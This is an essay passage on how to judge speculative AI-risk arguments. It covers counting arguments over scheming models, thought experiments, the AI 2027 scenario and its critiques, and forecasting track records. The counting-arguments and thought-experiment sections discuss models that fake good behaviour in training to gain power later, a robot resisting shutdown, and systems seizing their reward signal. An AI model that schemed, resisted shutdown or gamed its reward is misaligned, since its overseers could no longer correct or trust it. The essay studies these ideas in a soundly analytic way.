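Many people reject all such reference classes because they think AI is different. Governments have often kept control of large populations that hated them, but these people reply that a superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien than any population. A shortage of chips and data centres limits how fast AI can improve itself, but they reply that a smarter system might find a way round it. Critics say that arguments for AI risk depend mostly on this premise, and that no evidence can count against it, because its defenders can dismiss any precedent by saying the future system is outside the class and any obstacle by saying the system is clever enough to overcome it.

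The critics also argue that people are bad at this kind of reasoning. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists disagree about how much the internet added to national income. If people can't agree on the causes of past events, they are likely to do even worse at predicting the effects of a system that nobody has built.

One reply is that precedent is a poor guide when the mechanism is new. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but nobody designed them to, so their history is weak evidence about whether AI will. Reasoning about the mechanism may be the best way to approach such a question, even if people often do it badly.

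Both sides are partly right, because "AI is different" can be a general claim or a specific one. Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so people would make the general claim whether or not AI was dangerous, and it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A specific difference can be informative. For example, anyone with the files can copy an AI system in minutes, which makes a failure harder to contain but also lets developers run thousands of tests before release. Anyone who cites this difference has to consider both effects. Someone who dismisses the reassuring history of technology because AI is too different may also have to dismiss alarming analogies to evolution and conquest for the same reason.

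### Counting arguments

Some people count possibilities instead of relying on precedent. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training because it wants to gain power later. A huge variety of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, since it is more likely to get whatever it wants if its developers don't change its goals first. A model that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal. So there are "more" possible schemers that do well in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for models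 that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them by standard methods.

Arguments like this rely on something close to the principle of indifference, the objective Bayesians' rule of spreading credence evenly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that this rule can give conflicting answers to the same question. In his example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, and we want to know the probability that the next cube has a side of 5 centimetres or less. If we spread our credence evenly over lengths, the answer is one half. But we could just as well spread it evenly over volumes, which run from 0 to 1,000 cubic centimetres. A cube with a 5-centimetre side has a volume of 125 cubic centimetres, so the answer would then be one eighth. Both descriptions cover exactly the same cubes, and we know nothing about the factory that would justify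 choosing one over the other.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will overfit, learning their training examples but failing on new ones, which is well known to be false. One network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to each pair has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of the ways that fit the 992 examples get the other pairs wrong, but networks trained like this do learn to add new pairs. Training can also produce networks that overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and these were often close to the good networks that ordinary training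 finds.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible networks provides no evidence about which ones training will find. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

Carlsmith replied with an example. Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he played golf another day, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. We would then know that counting can mislead us about Bob, but still know little about where he ate. To draw a conclusion about scheming from the absence of overfitting, we would need to know which properties training selects for, and whether schemers have them.

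Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that a proper count never predicted overfitting, because training adjusts a network's parameters, and more settings of the parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. Once we count settings instead of functions, we should expect a network to learn the simple rule for addition. But "pursue some goal or other" may also be simple, so this count could still favour schemers. Another commenter doubted that this version of the argument depended on counting at all. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The commenter also described an experiment in which an AI system learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin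 in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to make the system go for the coin, rather than learn any of the enormous number of strange rules that would also have fitted those games.

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by SE Gyges, compares these arguments to the creationist argument that functioning proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen without God. The creationist argument counts the possibilities but ignores the process that selects among them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives a similar example in reply to a commenter. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among such animals, because evolution favoured them. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that favours not killing people, as evolution favoured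 legs. The commenter agreed that the details of training almost entirely determine the outcome, but thought the count still gives some evidence, because friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable way of counting. The author accepted that it gives some evidence, but thought a count should matter less the further it is from how developers really train AI.

Counting arguments also depend on whether goals are the right thing to count. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. For the cubes, that might be the setting on the factory's machine that determines their size. If a model had a separate component that held its goal and drove the rest of its behaviour, counting the goals that could go there would make some sense. Belrose and Pope think models have no such component,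 and that a "goal" is just our description of a pattern in what they do. Carlsmith answered that some goals do explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. Researchers may be able to settle part of this disagreement by looking inside trained models.

A count of possible goals can only help to set a prior, and anything further has to come from evidence about training. There are just as many possible scheming goals in a world where training reliably produces honest models as in one where it doesn't, so by the test for persuasive arguments, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those worlds. Suppose the minister starts from Carlsmith's 25%. To get down to Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, she would need evidence 333 times more probable if training avoids schemers than if it produces them. Belrose and Pope do mention some evidence about training, for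 instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a chance to escape. Two independent pieces of evidence like this, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would lower her estimate to 3.6%, which is still 36 times their figure.

### Thought experiments

Thought experiments at least describe how an outcome would come about. They can also show, without any data, that a view contradicts itself. Galileo used one against the traditional view that heavier objects fall faster. If that view were right, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than both. Galileo could not have worked out how fast the stones fall from this argument alone.

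The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The example refutes the claim that only a system designed to value its own survival would resist being shut down. It doesn't show that trained systems pursue goals as single-mindedly as this robot. Russell could have told the story just as easily whether or not they do, so its likelihood ratio on that question is about 1.

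In "Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor" (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues for giving thought experiments a larger role. He uses "anchor" to mean something familiar from which to predict what future AI will be like. Current AI is the obvious anchor, but systems sometimes acquire new abilities abruptly as they get larger, and extrapolating from older systems misses them. Human beings are a second anchor, though AI systems differ from people in many ways. The third is a thought experiment in which we imagine a system that is extremely good at achieving some objective and ask what it would do. Each anchor can mislead, but probably in different ways. The third is most useful for predicting behaviour that weak systems couldn't show, such as acting well only when someone is watching.

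Thought experiments can also reveal flaws in a proposed safety plan. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* discusses a method in which one researcher, the Builder, argues that a plan is safe, and another, the Breaker, imagines a case where it fails. The essay warns against mistaking the Breaker's cases for predictions. AI safety researchers often describe wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. They are claiming only that training scores can't rule out a system whose goal is high reward, because it can get the same scores as one whose goal is what the reward was meant to encourage.

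One imagined failure is enough to show that a plan isn't guaranteed to work. To show that the plan will probably fail, a critic also has to estimate how likely failure is. A plan with many possible failures can be likely to fail even if each one is unlikely.

A commenter on the essay worried that researchers who play this game keep assuming that speculative dangers are real, and so end up exploring only "a tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. Suppose developers take a model that has learned from human data and reward it for approaching diamonds. The Breaker points out that the model might come to want the reward instead of the diamonds. The commenter guessed that such a model would have a clear concept of a diamond but no detailed picture of its own training, so it might well learn to want diamonds. Researchers could test this, but if they treat the Breaker's case as decisive,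 they may abandon a simple method before anyone has tried it. The essay's author replied that the Builder is free to answer the Breaker with this sort of argument. The rules do allow that, but it doesn't show that people who play the game give the Builder's answers enough weight.

Followers of the philosopher David Hume have a more general objection. Hume thought we learn what causes what only from experience, and he warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together". The claim that a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of a superintelligent AI. On this view, people should be much less certain about AI risk and pay more attention to experiments on real systems than to chains of reasoning.

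The advice about experiments is sound. But we have no more experience of superintelligent AI being safe than of it being dangerous, so Hume's principle does not support a very low estimate of the risk. The principle also allows thought experiments that combine things we do have experience of, such as how people pursue goals, how institutions fail and how current AI systems respond to training. The combination may behave in a way that the parts never did, so a thought experiment is better at suggesting what to test than at predicting the result.

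### Scenarios and extrapolated curves

A scenario puts many imagined events in order and gives them dates. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent in 2027. In one ending the developers keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

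Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, that the team chose what they thought most likely for the main questions, such as how fast AI would improve and whether it would share human goals. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI ends up with in the story.

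A scenario built only from the most likely event each month would be too normal. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. Each month will most likely pass without a strange event, but over three years there is a 67% chance of at least one. This is a good reason to include some surprises in a scenario, but also a reason not to expect those particular ones.

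Writing a scenario can expose problems that are easy to miss in a general argument. One team tried for a while to write an ending in which people slowed down for long enough to make AI safe with a comfortable margin, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. Their failure is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though it also partly reflects what a few writers could imagine.

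The story drew on a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do everything an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two models extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, where length means how long the task takes people. The model gave about 45% weight to steady exponential growth and about 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

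A computational physicist published the most detailed criticism: titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, began with the shape of the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting horizon. When a reader reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, although its median was 2035.

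*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Working backwards, the first doubling would take more than 16 years, and the infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away. This answers the complaint about nanoseconds, but the forecast from the real starting point still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

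That number is hard to check early enough for the check to be useful. The predictions below come from two curves that both start at 15 minutes and have a first doubling time of 4.5 months, leaving out any speedup from AI doing AI research.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
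| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the curves differ by only about a fifth, which is too little to detect with noisy measurements. Two years later, one curve predicts an AI that can do tasks that take a week or two, and the other predicts an AI that can do tasks that take about five years of full-time work.

titotal makes the same point with real data. He fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, with three adjustable numbers in each, and could hardly see a difference in how well they fitted. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend if allowed to explain away a few awkward points, and their dates for superhuman coders ran from less than a year away to never. The team liked this section and said it "would have been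 very at home on our own blog".

He also found errors. The second, more complicated model was supposed to use a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research, but the code took its dates from the forecasters' own judgement. The first model overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The speed was meant to rise from 1.1 times normal at the start to 8.5 times by the time of superhuman coders. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these, which is about 3.1. The team had meant to take the geometric mean of the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. Correcting this bug moved the median date by about nine months. With other corrections and improvements, some prompted by a second critic, the first model's median on Lifland's figures moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from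 about 55% to 30%.

The team still defended faster-than-exponential growth, and by 2026 Lifland put its probability at 90%. He thinks AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady exponential growth would never reach infinity. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. The first argument is plausible, but it leaves open when growth would start to outpace an exponential. Lifland calls the shape of the curve "very hard to set", and he says his belief in eventual faster-than-exponential growth isn't very sensitive to past data. He chose his number for the 10% partly by asking himself how hard different doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied.

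This was a sensible precaution, but it means the number rests on his intuition about tasks no AI can yet do. The smooth curve passes close to METR's points, but other curves fit them almost as well, so the points give little support to the date where this one ends.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of this dispute is about how closely a model should have to match past data. His *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says that titotal demands a very close match throughout, and goes too far in several places. The AI 2027 team argues in its defence that people must make decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. titotal would prefer plans that work whatever happens, but *The practical value of flawed models* doubts that such plans exist for governing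 AI.

A flawed model can help, and this one let titotal find specific errors that he couldn't have found in an unexplained guess. But a model helps readers only if they give it the right weight, and the story that accompanied this one probably made that harder.

### How imagining an outcome makes it seem more probable

Psychologists have found that people think an outcome is more likely after they have imagined or explained it, even when they learn nothing new. John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely than those who imagined a bad season to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season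 game.

Inventing an explanation has a similar effect. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people the case history of a real psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. People rated the event as more likely after explaining it, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. Larry Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that 47% of the homeowners who had imagined using cable television later subscribed to it, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its advantages.

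Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed that to explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. This changes how she sees the problem, interprets the evidence and decides what to look for next, and she doesn't fully change back afterwards. Several teams have found the effect with different tasks, so it is probably real. But we know less about its size, because most of the experiments were small and took place long before researchers commonly registered their methods in advance.

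Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine having an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. So a vivid story about AI might lead people to overestimate a risk, while a real danger that is hard to picture, such as a slow loss of human influence, might get too little attention.

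Adding details to a scenario can make people overestimate its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 professional forecasters and planners at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. This is a clear case of the conjunction fallacy, since two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Mentioning the invasion gave people a reason why relations might break down, which raised their estimates by more than the extra condition lowered them.

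This conjunction effect is easy to reproduce, especially with the famous Linda question. After reading that Linda was a politically active philosophy student, 85% of the people in one of Tversky and Kahneman's groups thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers ask. Fewer people make the mistake if they are asked how many people out of 100 fit each description, if they earn money for a right answer, or if they can discuss the question with others. Some critics think people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the result with the forecasters, because neither group of forecasters saw the other group's question.

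*AI 2027* has many details that work like the invasion of Poland. For example, China's theft of an American company's AI explains why the company won't slow down. The theft may make the race more believable to a reader, but a race with this theft is less likely than a race that starts in any way.

### How well considering the opposite works

Simply telling people to be fair doesn't seem to reduce their bias much. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually think the study on their own side is better, and come away more convinced than before. Participants who were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible were about as biased as those who had no special instructions. The bias largely disappeared among those told to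 ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

Similar methods work in other settings, though not always as well. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) found that people answering general-knowledge questions were somewhat less overconfident if they wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason why it might be right made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that considering an alternative other than the exact opposite also helps, provided it is plausible.

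Asking people to imagine too many alternative outcomes can also bias their judgment. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an event was predictable all along. People could easily list two ways things could have turned out differently, but having to list ten made their hindsight bias worse. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the other outcomes weren't very likely. An expert on AI risk who struggles to think of a tenth way for things to go well could make the same mistake.

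The alternative scenario also has to differ at the step in question. *AI 2027* has two endings, but superhuman AI arrives in 2027 in both, so a reader who carefully considers both has still only imagined very fast progress. To correct for that, she would have to imagine progress slowing down, perhaps using titotal's flatter curves.

The minister's second step is to write a short account of how companies could build very capable systems that never want power. In her account, developers might train the systems on tasks with clear limits, catch early signs of trouble, and earn more from tools than from agents that act on their own. If this is nearly as convincing as the adviser's argument, she learns that people can easily find persuasive arguments for either conclusion. She might then raise her 60% to 85%, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the adviser's argument from 1.5 to 1.06. Hearing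 the argument should then raise her estimate from 10% to about 10.5%, instead of to 14%.

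## What answered questions show about speculative judgement

Since the minister can't yet check whether advanced AI will seek power, she can look at how her advisers did on related questions that now have answers, and give more weight to the ones who did well. She can test methods the same way, by checking how often forecasts from trend lines, scenarios and expert surveys have been right.

### Borrowing a track record

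This substitute depends on how far accuracy carries over from one kind of question to another. Suppose an adviser's score on last year's questions was one standard deviation better than average, which would put her ahead of about 84% of forecasters. If r is the correlation between accuracy on those questions and accuracy on questions about 2100, then, in standard deviations:

expected advantage on the 2100 questions = r × advantage on last year's questions

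If r is 0.6, the minister should expect the adviser to be 0.6 standard deviations better than average about 2100. If r is zero, the adviser's record is irrelevant. Kahneman and Tversky shrank the expert's impression of the manuscript in the same way, but a publisher can find out how often an expert correctly picks which of two books will sell better. Nobody can calculate r for questions about 2100 until someone has scored a lot of them.

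Accuracy carries over when the new questions resemble the old ones. The forecasting specialists in the 2022 tournament were superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by doing exceptionally well in an earlier contest on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters kept performing well on geopolitical questions for several years. Their scores would have fallen back to average if they had only been lucky.

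A question about AI takeover differs from forecasting tournament questions in its subject and in how far ahead it looks. A forecaster can often predict next year's election from polls, but small errors about growth rates compound over decades. Tournament questions are also unusual because organisers choose ones that will have clear answers soon. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real problems are much messier. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that existential risk has "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that it is hard to find questions that resolve soon and also bear on the distant future.

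### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, partly to test this kind of transfer. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed groups, with a chance to revise at each stage. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Karger (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that months of discussion hardly brought the superforecasters and experts closer to agreement.

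By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three of the measures are benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

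| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four scores depend on how fast AI improves in general, so an expert who correctly expected fast progress would have done well on every row for that reason alone. If the results were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Because they aren't, the right ratio is probably much closer to 3.

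That wouldn't change an estimate of extinction risk very much. If the minister had given equal weight to the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, her estimate would have been 1.7%. A ratio of 3 in the experts' favour would raise it to 2.3%, and trusting them completely would raise it to 3%. These changes assume that people who predict test scores better also predict extinction better.

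The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The Olympiad result therefore doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate technology.

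Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

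The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. "Nothing will change" is a good forecast in most years but would be completely wrong in the year that AI transformed the world. So a high score on questions like these is weak evidence of whether someone would notice such a year coming.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions had different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave about the same range of risk estimates as everyone else, so the minister can't get a better estimate from this tournament by listening only to them.

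This result shows only that accurate and inaccurate participants tended to give similar risk estimates. It doesn't show that r is zero, because nobody knows yet whose risk estimates are right. The most and least accurate groups were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, and 38 questions are too few to rank individuals reliably. The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a better test, and the Forecasting Research Institute has separately asked worried and sceptical forecasters which questions resolving by then would most change their minds.

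### One-year forecasts of AI

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of that year. Most already took AI's risks seriously. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

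| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
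| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, given how much several of the benchmarks changed in a year. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue the companies reached and about three times the actual level of public concern. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but Epoch AI thinks that explains only part of the revenue gap.

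People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. This is unsurprising, because a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing workers. Rival views can also agree about the next year but disagree about the next ten, as the two time-horizon curves for *AI 2027* did. In that case, a year of results can't show which view is better.

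The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. At the start, the best AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's tests. The median expert predicted that the record would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. About four-fifths of the growth that the two groups expected by December had appeared before the survey closed.

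The timing of METR's publication explains part of the jump, and the year isn't over. But the forecasts will be right only if progress slows sharply. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author made a similar forecast in January and by early March thought it was clearly too conservative.

The panel's longer-range answers are much harder to check. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens, the median expert's estimate of the date was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

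Asking what a panel will agree on makes a vague question scorable, but it also changes the question. In an earlier round, panellists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a post on the EA Forum, objected that they couldn't choose "none of these". Another problem, titotal explained, was that the panellists had predicted how the panel would later vote, but the institute had reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who predicts that 60% will vote for "moderate" may be 60% sure of moderate progress, or may be sure that progress will be a borderline case that splits the voters. The institute revised its report, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge.

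The panel has also changed its mind. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If a person can predict which way her credence will move, she should move it now. A long series of upward revisions would therefore suggest that the panel was reacting too slowly, but a single revision doesn't show that.

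### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI 2027 team put numbers and dates into their scenario so that people could grade it. Early in 2026 they graded its first year themselves. For each prediction they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

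The average includes some predictions that were too fast and others that were too slow. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The time-horizon result depends on which prediction one grades. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the team's published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the graph.

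The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. The team also judged most of the descriptive passages to be on pace, but admitted that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

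Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague repeated the exercise later in the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. The rise from 65% may partly reflect their removal of older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They said their biggest error was about public interest in AI, which had not increased according to a survey. They also thought the scenario's prediction that China would pool its AI projects in mid-2026 looked wrong.

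This is a better record than most people would have expected of such a detailed story, but it covers the easiest part. The scenario's most important claims are that AI will automate its own development, become superintelligent and have goals its developers didn't intend. Companies' revenue in 2025 is little evidence about the goals of a superintelligent system. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that people can grade the capability forecasts strictly but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

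The team used the 65% to adjust its dates. If progress stayed at that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about speed. It is a reasonable way to update a scenario you already believe, but it can't show whether the later events will happen at all.

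In the later update, Kokotajlo noted that three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. The team used the same larger model for all three and chose many of the inputs by judgement. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement is some evidence for the estimate, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

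According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Someone who extrapolated from the 2025 revisions would have wrongly expected the forecasts to keep moving later.

People who grade their own predictions also have some freedom over what counts as right. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, graded ten of its forecasts and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes, and the report tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a widely read 2024 essay of the same name, marked three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as too early to settle.

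Even an exact success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that predicting sunrises with 100% accuracy isn't impressive. The fairest comparison is with someone else who answered the same questions, or with a simple rule like the trend line in the 2022 tournament.

### Forecasts over decades

Mid-twentieth-century forecasts can be tested over a horizon closer to the one that matters for AI. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded nonfiction predictions by three science fiction writers. It judged that, on the predictions it could settle, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right slightly less than half the time and Robert Heinlein much less often. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine.

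The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. He looked at other futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku, and found that most had been right only a small fraction of the time. He also thought Arb had graded too generously. In his view, the people who predicted well knew their subjects in detail and studied their own past mistakes, while the famous futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything.

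The two assessments covered different people and used different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser explained why we can learn so little from the historical record. Most old forecasts are too vague to grade, few came with probabilities, and it is difficult to work out afterwards how surprising a correct forecast should have been. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether a futurist who was right half the time had good judgement.

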